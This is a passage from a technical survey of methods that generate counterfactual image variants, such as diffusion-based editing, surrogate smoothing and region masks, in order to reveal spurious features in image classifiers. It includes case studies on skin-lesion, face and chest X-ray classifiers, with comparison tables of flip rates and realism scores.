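*Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, which separates such features. StylEx trains a GAN whose images depend on many style coordinates, each of which tends to control one visual property. A training loss keeps the classifier's score for each reconstructed photo close to its score for the original, so the coordinates retain the details the classifier uses. After training, StylEx changes one coordinate at a time, queries the classifier and keeps the coordinates that change the score most.

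Both methods need access to the classifier's gradients, because they backpropagate through it during training. They also need a new GAN for each classifier, so checking many models takes a lot of compute.

### Diffusion models steered by gradients

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit a photo x with one, a method first adds a moderate amount of noise:

z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

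where ε is random noise and a is the share of the original signal that remains. The noise hides fine detail but preserves the layout. The model then removes the noise in small steps, and at each step the method nudges the image in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target label.

The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME (2022) therefore runs a complete denoising process at every step to give the classifier a clean image. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *MaskDiME* that this makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of steps. In the settings they adopt from DiME, editing starts 60 steps away from a clean image, so one attempt takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. DiME tries up to three strengths of guidance.

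FastDiME replaces each nested run with a single estimate. It subtracts the noise ε̂ that the model predicts and rescales the result: x̂ = (z − √(1 − a) · ε̂)/√a. This is much faster, but the estimated image is cruder.

ACE adapts an adversarial attack to make meaningful changes to an image. In each round it adds noise to the current image, denoises it and feeds the result to the classifier. The gradient passes back through the denoising, which filters out much of the invisible pattern that an adversarial attack would normally add. A penalty on the total change keeps the altered image close to the original, and a final step called RePaint restores the original pixels wherever little has changed.

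Like DiME, DVCE adds noise once and guides the denoising, but it also uses a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. This robust classifier's gradient is more likely to correspond to something visible, so DVCE follows it after adjusting it to lie within a fixed angle of the original classifier's gradient. Each step therefore still raises the original classifier's score for the target label.

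A method that works on faces can fail on other images. Guo and colleagues collected results for three pairs of similar ImageNet animals, such as sorrel horses and zebras. DiME flipped none of the labels. ACE flipped 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and the penalty, and DVCE flipped 58% to 99%.

### Learning a word for each answer

TIME, the query-only method of Jeanneret and colleagues, uses a text-to-image model. It sorts a collection of photos by the label the classifier predicts. For each label, it learns an artificial word, a vector that makes the text-to-image model draw pictures like the photos with that label. To edit a photo, it works out which noise would have produced the photo under the word for its predicted label, then generates the image again from the same noise under the word for the other label.

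The images are grouped by the classifier's predictions rather than their true labels, so if the classifier labels every snowy photo a wolf, the word for "wolf" will include snow. But the word can also include features that correlate with the predictions without affecting them. If wolves in the collection tend to face the camera, the edit may turn the animal's head even though pose has no effect on the classifier's answer. A changed answer then shows that some part of the edit mattered, but not which part.

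Guo and colleagues collected results in which TIME's flip rate was 97.1% for smiles in a set of high-resolution faces, 89.9% for age and 81.8% for street scenes labelled "forward" or "slow down". TIME's street scenes also looked much less like real photos than ACE's. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values better. TIME scored 51.5 and ACE about 1.

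| Method | Access to the classifier | Preparation | Work for each variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Gradients during training | A GAN for each classifier | One pass through the GAN |
| StylEx | Gradients during training, then queries | A GAN for each classifier | Queries for many style coordinates |
| DiME | Gradients | A diffusion model for the type of image | A nested denoising run at every step |
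| ACE | Gradients | A diffusion model for the type of image | Repeated denoising, with high memory use |
| DVCE | Gradients | A diffusion model and a robust classifier | One guided denoising run |
| TIME | Predicted labels | Artificial words for each classifier | One inversion and one denoising run |

### When a realistic image is still adversarial

A generator excludes meaningless patterns, but the search can still exploit a quirk of the classifier. Some changes affect the classifier's score consistently across realistic photos, such as a closing mouth, which steadily lowers the "smiling" score. Other changes flip the label only in isolated cases, where a particular combination of lighting and skin texture happens to lower the score. A search for the smallest change that flips the label will often find one of these cases. The resulting photo is realistic, but the change is weak evidence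 of how the classifier behaves in general.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) test whether the changes that flip a classifier's answer are adversarial. They train a second network, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the classifier's answers. This copy should share broad trends in how the original's output varies with the image, but few of its accidental local irregularities. The non-adversarial rate is, of the changes that flip the original's answer, the share that also flip the copy's.

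The share of flips that the copy confirms can be very low. In one test, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to photos of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier on them. DiME flipped the classifier's answer on 88.5% of photos, but the copy confirmed only 12.4% of those flips.

Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, tries to follow the slopes and ignore the dips. It works as follows:

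1. **Smoothing.** Train a surrogate f̂ to imitate the classifier f while changing its answers more gradually.
2. **Search.** Pass the current image through a diffusion model and follow the gradient of f̂ back through the denoising steps.
3. **Lock.** Block changes that repeat those in an earlier variant.
4. **Sparsity.** Penalise the total change and restore the original pixels wherever the image has hardly changed.
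5. **Stopping.** Query the original classifier f, and repeat from step 2 until its answer has flipped.
6. **Ranking.** Group the finished variants by the kind of change they make.

The smoothing relies on how the surrogate learns. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, write the training loss as

KL(f̂ ‖ f) + λ₁·L(MixUp) + λ₂·L(label smoothing) + λ₃·L(adversarial).

The KL term measures how much the surrogate's answers differ from the classifier's. MixUp trains the surrogate on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, so its score changes steadily from one image to the other. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence, and adversarial training penalises abrupt changes in the surrogate's output when an image is altered slightly. The surrogate also uses activation functions chosen to give smoother gradients.

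The lock stops a search from reusing an earlier change, while the sparsity step favours changing as little as possible. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first variant removed the bow tie, the lock keeps the tie in place during the next search. Removing both the hat and the background would flip the answer, but the sparsity step favours removing the hat alone. The explorer applies RePaint at every step, so the search stays within sparse changes, whereas ACE applies it only after the search has ended, when restoring pixels can undo a flip.

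The ranking step takes variants from across the dataset, represents each by the direction in which it moved the image's code, and groups similar directions with k-means clustering. It then ranks the groups by the size of their average change, so a practitioner can start with the largest recurring changes instead of looking through hundreds of image pairs in random order.

The search follows the surrogate's gradient and uses the original classifier only to decide when to stop. In principle, it could therefore work on a black-box model that returns scores, if the examiner has suitable images to train the surrogate. The experiments don't test that setting, and in Zeid and Bender's version the surrogate copies the classifier's architecture.

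### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues judge variants by three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems.

Fidelity means the variant reflects what the model really does. One measure of it is the non-adversarial rate. Another is whether the variants change the feature the classifier relies on most as often as they should.

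Understandability means that a person can grasp the change, which is easier if few properties differ. To measure this, the researchers describe each image by a list of meaningful attributes and compute how much each one changed. Sparsity is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the other attributes to the change in the attribute that changed most. If the changes are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average of the last three is 0.067 and the sparsity is about 0.92. If all four attributes change equally, the sparsity is 0.

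Sufficiency means that the variants reveal enough of the classifier's reasons to act on. The explorer produces two variants of each photo, and their diversity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two changes. Diversity is 0 when both variants alter the same thing and 1 when they alter unrelated things.

The tests covered smiles, blond hair, the faces with copyright tags, and tumour tissue in which hospital and diagnosis correlated. They also included Square, a synthetic set of images in which the label depends on the brightness of a small square and correlates with the brightness of the background. Multiplying each method's flip rate by its non-adversarial rate gives the number of confirmed flips per 100 attempts:

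| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Blond hair | 41.0 | 59.0 | 39.2 | 89.0 |
| Smiling, with copyright tag | 19.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 94.0 |
| Square | 3.4 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 96.1 |
| Tumour tissue | 16.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.0 |

The explorer comes last on the plain smiling task, where it flipped only 81% of photos. Its advantage is largest on two of the tasks with a planted spurious feature, which matter most here, although on tumour tissue it only narrowly beats FastDiME. When the classifier was a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, the explorer's confirmed flips on the tagged faces fell to 42.5 per 100, still ahead of ACE at 32.2.

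The lock had a clear effect on diversity, which was 72.9% for the explorer on the smiling task and between 19.2% and 42.4% for the other methods. The explorer and ACE scored roughly the same on sparsity for the ordinary face tasks.

Bender and colleagues also removed each part of the explorer in turn on Square. Without smoothing, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Without the sparsity step, diversity fell from 95.5% to 6.5%, presumably because each variant then changed the square and the background together, so the lock had no distinct change to block.

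There are two reasons to discount these scores somewhat. First, the copy that confirms the flips and the surrogate that guides the search are both networks trained to imitate the same classifier, which gives the explorer an advantage over methods that follow the classifier's own gradient. Second, the competing methods did much better when the same research group ran them again. One test retrains the classifier on the variants and measures what share of its errors disappears. In the 2025 results for Square, the explorer removed 93.4% of errors and the best competitor 9.3%. In the 2026 paper that found the rail-track shortcut, Bender and colleagues report averages over four runs of 90.6% for the explorer, 69.1% for DiME and 66.3% for FastDiME.

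Zeid and Bender offer more direct evidence that the smoothing helps, because they changed only the source of the gradient in their method. On blond hair, the non-adversarial rate was 44.4% with the classifier's own gradient and 86.7% with the smoothed surrogate's. SmoothGrad, which averages the classifier's gradient over several noisy copies of the image, reached 80.0% without a surrogate. It produced fewer confirmed flips overall, 56 per 100 attempts against the surrogate's 72, but an examiner with gradient access could try it first.

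### Restricting the edit to one region

The explorer takes about 50 seconds to produce each variant on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Several methods from 2026 are much faster, mostly because they avoid nested denoising and change only part of the image.

MaskDiME combines FastDiME's single-step estimate with a mask. At each step it edits only the pixels to which the classifier is currently most sensitive (5% of the image for smiles and 10% for most other tasks), so the mask moves as the image changes. A second, narrower mask determines which changes appear in the clean image given to the classifier.

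Guo and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes when the classifier is detecting smiles. The single-step estimate alone changed the classifier's answer for 55.2% of photos, with an FID of 95.76. Stronger guidance changed the answer for every photo and reduced the FID to 15.94. Adding the masks reduced the FID to 0.71 and still changed every answer. The complete method ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and used about a tenth of ACE's memory.

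*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed amount of noise to an image and refines the noisy image up to 15 times at that noise level, instead of removing the noise gradually. After each refinement, a generator trained for the purpose predicts a clean image in one pass. The process stops once the target label's probability reaches 0.85. FiRe generated 1,000 variants of small face images in 6.37 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took.

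That comparison excludes preparation time. FiRe's generator took 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors for the same face dataset, whereas MaskDiME can reuse published models. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 variants, so it would have to produce nearly 100,000 variants to save as much time as the training took.

CLEAR, from the same research group, needs no new training. It edits a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation than editing the pixels but creates two problems. The classifier's guidance can oppose the changes the generator is making, and decompressing the image slightly alters parts that were meant to stay the same.

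Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, address the first problem by splitting the guidance u into a part u∥ along the generator's direction v and a part u⊥ at right angles to it. When u opposes v, they use

u⊥ + (1 − β)·u∥, with β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If the cosine is −0.25, for example, β is 0.5 and half of the opposing part remains. On smiles, keeping all of that part raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47. Removing all of it raised the FID to 3.66 and lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

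To keep the rest of the image unchanged, CLEAR marks an editable region and, at the end, copies the original pixels back everywhere else. This step reduces the average squared error outside the region from 0.011 to exactly zero. On face images of 256 by 256 pixels, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME.

Zero error outside the edited region means that nothing there changed, which makes it easier to tell what caused a flip. It doesn't show that the region is the right one, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. CLEAR chooses the region from a heat map of the classifier's attention, keeping the largest connected patch and discarding the rest. If a smile classifier relied on both the mouth and a copyright tag in the corner, CLEAR would probably select the mouth and leave the tag fixed. An edit restricted to 5% of the pixels also could not change a colour cast or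 blur that covers the whole photo. FiRe selects its regions in a similar way, though it keeps patches from earlier steps editable. So the methods that best preserve unrelated parts of an image are also likely to miss the kinds of feature that heat maps miss.

### Editing one property at a time

A mask cannot separate two features that occupy the same pixels, such as hair colour and the apparent sex of a face. The disentangled diffusion autoencoder, which Bender and colleagues used to find the rail-track shortcut, separates them in a different space.

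It uses a large pretrained vision model to turn a photo into a vector z, and a dictionary of directions in that space, each of which ideally represents one property. An edit changes the photo's coefficient for one direction v from c to c′:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)·v.

A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image. The method sets c′ to the highest or lowest value in a validation set. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an earlier version that reversed the sign of c instead and sometimes produced vectors that the decoder couldn't render well.

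To choose edits for a classifier, the method fits a linear model P(z) = w·z + b to the classifier's scores. Changing the coefficient of v by −P(z)/(w·v) would bring the photo to the linear model's boundary. For example, if P(z) is 1.5 and w·v is 0.5, the coefficient must fall by 3. An edit that can go further than that should flip the answer. The method then decodes the edited image and queries the real classifier to check. It never needs the classifier's gradients.

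The check matters because the linear model is often wrong. In one experiment, Bender and colleagues selected training photos so that a jet of water became a shortcut for recognising fireboats. For the water-jet direction, the linear model predicted 444 flips, but only 109 decoded images changed the real classifier's answer, and 92 of those had also changed in the intended direction. For another direction, it predicted 309 flips, but only 4 images passed both checks.

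The method is fast because each variant requires one edit and one decoding run. It produced 47.8 variants a second on Square, about 2,400 times the explorer's rate, and 14.3 a second on faces. The advantage shrinks with larger generators. On tumour tissue, the method produced 0.35 variants a second, 17 times the explorer's rate but slightly below FastDiME's.

Single-property edits flip the classifier less often. On a classifier trained to confuse blond hair with being female, the autoencoder achieved 58.9 confirmed flips per 100 photos, compared with 96.5 for the explorer. Bender and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the classifier's use of both cues. If an edit darkens the hair but leaves the face alone, the face still counts towards "blond", and the edit has close to an even chance of flipping the answer. A failed flip therefore doesn't show that hair colour is irrelevant, and the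 change in score would show how much it contributes.

The separation isn't complete either. On ImageNet photos, the edits often rearranged the whole scene. The "tracks" edit, for instance, often produced a view down a track with no railway car on it, which the classifier labelled a freight car. That still reveals a fault in the classifier, but the edit changed much more than the tracks.

### Attractive images and revealing ones

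A variant is meant to show which feature a classifier uses, and this can conflict with an image editor's goal of producing a convincing picture. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor image that shows the feature clearly is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. The standard measures often give the beautiful image a higher score.

FID, for example, may favor a variant that copies most of the original photo, because its statistics will be nearly the same as a real photo's whatever the edited part shows. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

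A more serious flaw is that a popular measure of restraint can penalize changes that reveal a spurious feature. It counts how many facial attributes changed besides the one the classifier is supposed to detect, and a lower count is considered better. On one set of smiles, FiRe changed 1.71 attributes on average and MaskDiME 2.78, which Zeng and colleagues present as an improvement. But if a smile classifier relies on heavy makeup, a variant that flips its answer by removing the makeup without changing the mouth would expose the fault, and the measure would count the missing makeup as an unwanted change.

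Early stopping involves a similar choice, because the earliest sufficient change looks better but a stronger one may be easier for a person to recognise. Without early stopping, FiRe's variants moved the classifier's output slightly further, but their FID on high-resolution smiles worsened from 1.98 to 3.47. The main comparisons for MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR don't report whether a retrained copy of the classifier confirms the flips, so we can't tell how many of the variants behind their near-100% flip rates are adversarial. DiME's result on the tagged faces shows that this share can be large.

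An ugly image doesn't necessarily reveal what the classifier relies on, though. On the smiling task, the explorer covered some smiles with heavy makeup and outlined other faces in black without touching the mouth. The 2025 paper presents these as two different strategies of the classifier. On the blond-hair task, the explorer painted masks and textures on faces, which the 2026 paper considers artefacts that happen to fool several networks at once. Testing the images on a retrained copy can't settle which interpretation is right, because a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data will fool the copy too.

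Retraining on the variants gives some evidence, since artefacts should do little to improve a classifier's performance on faces. On blond hair, the autoencoder's variants removed 35.5% of the classifier's errors on average and the explorer's removed 23.4%, although the explorer's figure comes from a single run. This favours the autoencoder's cleaner edits, at least for that task. On Square, where the two features occupy separate areas, the explorer still did better.

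Better generators can ease the conflict. Zeid and Bender adapted the explorer to Stable Diffusion 3, a general image generator, so it needs no generator of its own and can edit photos of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, it changed both the eyes and the hair of people a classifier had labelled blond, which suggested that the classifier relied on blue eyes as a spurious feature. FastDiME, which had to shrink the photos, did not reveal this feature.

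A general generator is also trained on more than the classifier's training data, so it is more likely to be able to draw the wolf on grass. For images of tumour tissue in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated, Zeid and Bender used a tissue-image generator trained on broader data. Retraining the classifier on this generator's variants removed 47.9% of its errors, compared with 22.2% for the original explorer. They attribute the improvement to the more varied training data, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

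## How is a difference between two images turned into a named feature?

After a search finds a variant of an image that flips the model's decision, someone still has to name what changed and find out whether it matters on other inputs. A wolf photo and its variant may differ in the ground, the light and the shape of the ears, but a person comparing them may notice only the ground. Even if the ground caused the flip, the classifier might use it in only one photo out of a thousand.

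Researchers have tried four ways of using pairs of images to support a claim about the model. They have asked experts to describe the pairs, measured the pairs with other classifiers, tallied changes over many inputs, and named a feature in advance and edited it in. Each method gets its feature names from a different source, which limits the features it can find.

### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

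In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used expert descriptions to audit five classifiers that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm was an academic model, and a later version had approval for use in Europe. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier. SIIM-ISIC was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition but used 3 networks instead of 90.

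The dermoscopic photos, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, came from ISIC. The ordinary clinical photos came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online atlases. The researchers kept only melanomas and the harmless growths that resemble them, which left 20,260 dermoscopic and 889 clinical images.

The audit needed gradients, so DeGrave and colleagues extracted the apps' networks from their installation files and rebuilt them in software that can compute them. They then used a modified form of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration to train ten generators, one for each pairing of classifier and image source. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

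In the original method, the discriminator compares a generated image with real images that received the target score. The generator may then copy anything those images have in common, whether or not the classifier uses it. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with all real images instead. To test the change, they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma photo used to train the generator, though the classifier had never seen such a dot. The original design altered the dot, so an expert could have mistakenly named it as a feature the classifier relied on. The revised design left the dot unchanged.

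For each photo, the generator made two variants, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The dermatologists compared these with each other, not with the original photo. If a generator slightly brightens every image it produces, both variants are brightened, so the flaw doesn't show up as a difference between them.

A photo stayed in the study only if its two variants fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold for all five classifiers and neither dermatologist saw artefacts in them. The researchers used the 92 clinical photos that passed and 100 dermoscopic ones, which makes 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

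Two board-certified dermatologists independently described every pair. The software shuffled the pairs and randomly put the malignant variant on the left or the right, so the dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which variant it had classified as malignant. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed whatever differences they saw. The researchers grouped these phrases into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

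Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in the majority of pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant variant, and dermatologists also associate darker pigmentation with malignancy. For ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data, it usually appeared in the benign variant instead.

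Several other differences lay outside the lesion:

- **Colour balance.** The dermatologists noted a pinker background in up to 42% of dermoscopic pairs, with the highest figure for SIIM-ISIC. The tint often covered the whole picture, which points to lighting or camera settings.
- **Skin texture.** More prominent skin grooves went with the benign variants of Scanoma and ModelDerm, but rarely came up for the other three classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues describe this pattern without stating a count.
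- **Darker background skin.** This was the second most frequent difference in clinical photos, and it consistently went with the malignant variant. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training photos showed only light skin.

The last of these differences has at least two possible names, skin tone and lighting. The generators may mix up the two, so the pairs can't show which one the classifiers respond to. DeGrave and colleagues consider both worrying, because camera makers often tune colour for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting could still treat dark skin differently.

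DeGrave and colleagues warn that the frequencies depend not only on the classifier's sensitivity but also on how many photos a feature could apply to, which changes the generator tends to make, and what a dermatologist can see. A faint change that moves the score a lot may go unrecorded. The 42% figure is therefore not a direct measure of how strongly SIIM-ISIC relies on pinkness.

Colour was the one feature the researchers could check directly, since software can shift an image's colour without redrawing anything. They shifted all 20,260 dermoscopic images towards a range of tints and ran the classifiers again. The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists had noted. For example, pinker images lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's. But DeepDerm's score changed the most, falling by 0.17, even though the dermatologists had noted colour most often for SIIM-ISIC. No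 comparable tool could add skin grooves or remove a pigment network without changing the rest of the image, so the evidence for those features comes only from the image pairs.

The dermatologists also chose which variant of each pair looked more like a melanoma. Their choices agreed best with Scanoma's, although other classifiers in the study were more accurate, so a classifier that relies on features that look sensible to an expert isn't necessarily more accurate.

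Once a feature has a name, people start to explain it. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggesting that a classifier's training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. The audit did not test this. Hair was typically associated with the benign variant in its dermoscopic images, and with the malignant variant only in some clinical results.

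### Classifiers as readers

Specialists' time is expensive, and their descriptions need sorting before anyone can count them. Counterfactual alignment, the method of *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, replaces the human reader with other classifiers, each trained to detect one attribute. An edit lowers the score of the classifier under examination, f_b. The examiner then feeds the same edited image to a second classifier, f₁, and computes the relative change:

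[f₁(x′) − f₁(x)] / [f_b(x′) − f_b(x)]

Suppose an edit lowers a "pointy nose" score from 0.9 to 0.3 and an "arched eyebrows" score from 0.8 to 0.5. The relative change is −0.3/−0.6, or 0.5. A value near 1 means the two scores change by similar amounts in the same direction, 0 means the second does not change, and a negative value means it changes in the opposite direction. A correlation would be less informative here because it can be high even when the second score barely changes.

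The method edits an image by following the gradient of f_b through an image autoencoder until the score has dropped by 0.6 or stops falling. It therefore needs gradient access to f_b, but only query access to the classifiers applied to the result.

The researchers applied this to face classifiers, averaging over 400 images per attribute. Pointy noses and arched eyebrows had a positive relative change, which they consider unintuitive and probably the result of a spurious correlation. In two other cases, correlations in the training labels would have given the wrong answer about what the classifiers relied on. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the labels, but edits aimed at one hardly affected the score for the other. Pointy noses and smiles were only weakly correlated in the labels, yet their scores moved together.

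However, a second classifier only gives a score, and that score may have the same fault as the first classifier's. In the paper's example, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give low scores to beach scenes. Changing a farm to a beach lowers both scores, so the cow classifier seems to depend on chickens. The paper proposes using several classifiers trained on different datasets to name the difference. The face experiments didn't do this. Their 40 attribute classifiers differ only in the weights of the final layer, so some of the alignment between noses and eyebrows could come from the features they share below it.

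The researchers also planted a bias by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to a "smiling" score. For one face, the relative change with eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, so the method detected the addition. This measures how far the eyebrow score moved, not how much it contributed to the fall in the combined score. Because the eyebrow score has a weight of 0.3, it accounts for 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of that fall. An examiner who doesn't know the weights can't calculate that contribution.

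Comparing models can still help. Waterbirds is a collection of bird photos with artificial backgrounds, in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. The relative change with a separate water detector was 0.35 for an ordinary classifier of water birds, 0.25 for a model trained to minimise its error on the worst-performing subgroup, and 0.42 for one trained by giving extra weight to earlier mistakes. Models with a lower relative change were better at ranking photos with misleading backgrounds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three scored 0.69, 0.92 and 0.65, in the same order.

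### Counting over many images

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, attach the names before making the edits. A segmentation model divides each photo into regions and labels them "rock", "tree", "person" and so on. Software then blurs, recolours or repaints one region at a time, and the classifier answers again. The counterfactual frequency of a label l is

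CoF(l) = the number of regions labelled l whose alteration changes the classifier's answer.

The count requires nothing from the classifier except its predicted label, so this works on a black-box model.

In one test, Hinns and Martens trained a small network to recognise six actions, using photos in which all the climbers were on natural rock. The network classified 99.43% of the training photos correctly, but only 21.41% of test photos with different surroundings, such as indoor climbing walls. The table pointed to this problem using only the training photos. Rock regions caused 46.2% of the flips away from "climbing", followed by trees at 11.7%.

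Such a table doesn't distinguish valid features from spurious ones. For "racing", most flips came from edits to cars and motorcycles, which are reasonable evidence of a race. The count also depends on the edit. Blurring snow or still water barely changes the image, so the table would show few flips even if a classifier relied on either one.

A feature's rank can also depend on which images its percentage is calculated over. Hinns and Martens trained a classifier on photos of horses and zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse photos. Removing a watermark changed the classifier's answer in 1.2% of all images, which ranked watermarks seventh, behind features such as trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and fences. When they counted only images in which the segmentation model had found the feature, watermarks ranked first at 24.5%. The first figure measures how often the feature matters across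 the dataset, and the second how often it matters when present. Banners followed closely at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%, so someone who didn't know about the planted watermarks would have had little reason to single them out from either ranking.

They also examined a published classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photos of rowing boats. Repainting the water as grass changed the prediction for 68.8% of regions labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". Some of the repainted photos also had unintended changes, including to the rowers' faces.

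Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, tally attributes instead of regions. They begin with a collection of faces whose labels record properties such as lipstick, glasses and wavy hair, and train a small model g_a to predict each attribute a. For an original x and its variant x′, the attribute's score is

φ_a = [g_a(x′) − g_a(x)] / range of a.

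The range is 1 for an attribute that is either present or absent. If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. This calculation is close to counterfactual alignment but doesn't divide by the change in the examined classifier's own score.

A feature's scores could cancel out when added over many faces, because some variants raise the classifier's output and others lower it. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore reverse the sign for faces whose original output was above 0.5. Adding lipstick to raise a "young" score and removing it to lower the score then count in the same direction.

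Goldwasser and Hooker applied this method to 100 variants for each of three classifiers, which judged whether a face was young, attractive or male. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the leading features for all three, and were associated with "young", "attractive" and "female" respectively. Goldwasser and Hooker call these results intuitive. We would also expect them if the classifiers had learned the grooming habits of the celebrities in the photos, and an age classifier that responds to lipstick will misjudge many people.

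### Naming the feature first

The remaining approach is the targeted edit, which *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates with a chain of three models. The first writes a caption for a photo. The second, a language model, changes one thing in the caption, which may be the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture (a sculpture instead of a photo, for instance). The third, an image generator, edits the photo to match the new caption. Filters discard captions that alter the labelled object and images that don't reflect the new wording.

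The language model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, learned to make these edits from only 600 examples written by GPT-3.5. The classifier being tested does not affect the choice of edit.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 15 ImageNet categories in which models are known to rely on context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The second row is a baseline in which the generator redrew each photo from its original caption. For the third row, a simpler program replaced a random word in the caption.

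| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Redrawn, same caption | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Redrawing alone barely lowered accuracy, so the drop of 4.2 to 8.0 points in the last row comes from the content of the edits. But some of that drop may come from edits that made the original label wrong. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 variants and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer showed the labelled object, even a perfect classifier would have lost up to five points on the variants. The sample is too small to determine how much of the drop came from wrong labels.

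The individual features are more convincing than the average. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups that most changed the probability of the correct label. ResNet-50's score for "dog sled" depended on the breed of the dogs, and replacing huskies with schnauzers could make it miss the sled. Its score for "howler monkey" depended on the colour of the background, and its score for "seat belt" depended on the type of vehicle, even though the vehicle was barely visible. Few people would dispute that the dog's breed is a spurious feature, since any breed can pull a dog sled.

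*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) starts with a specific object that a classifier is suspected of relying on. Patients with heart disease often have pacemakers, and doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. A classifier could therefore detect the treatment instead of the disease, which would make it useless for patients who haven't been treated yet.

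The test uses FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, but guides the edits with a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers. Each edit adds or removes a pacemaker, and the diagnostic classifier then scores the original and edited images. The test needs no access to the diagnostic classifier beyond these scores, and the test images don't need diagnosis labels.

To find out whether the test works, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the suspected feature. At 50%, the feature carried no information about the label. They repeated this for ruler marks in photos of skin lesions and for smiles in a classifier of age. The table gives the average absolute change in the classifier's score after the edit:

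| Task and suspected feature | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in every row, as expected, but it isn't zero in the last column. The output of a classifier trained on balanced data still changed by 0.12 when a pacemaker appeared or disappeared, so a change of 0.12 or 0.15 in an unfamiliar classifier's output would be hard to interpret without a comparison like this.

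The direction of the score change helps show whether the model relies on a feature. At 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered the score for an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. At 50%, both averages were within 0.02 of zero because the remaining increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Adding a chest drain raised the score for a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Perhaps the edits left traces of the drains behind, or other signs of illness kept the score up. An examiner who only removed drains would have seen little sign that the model relied on them.

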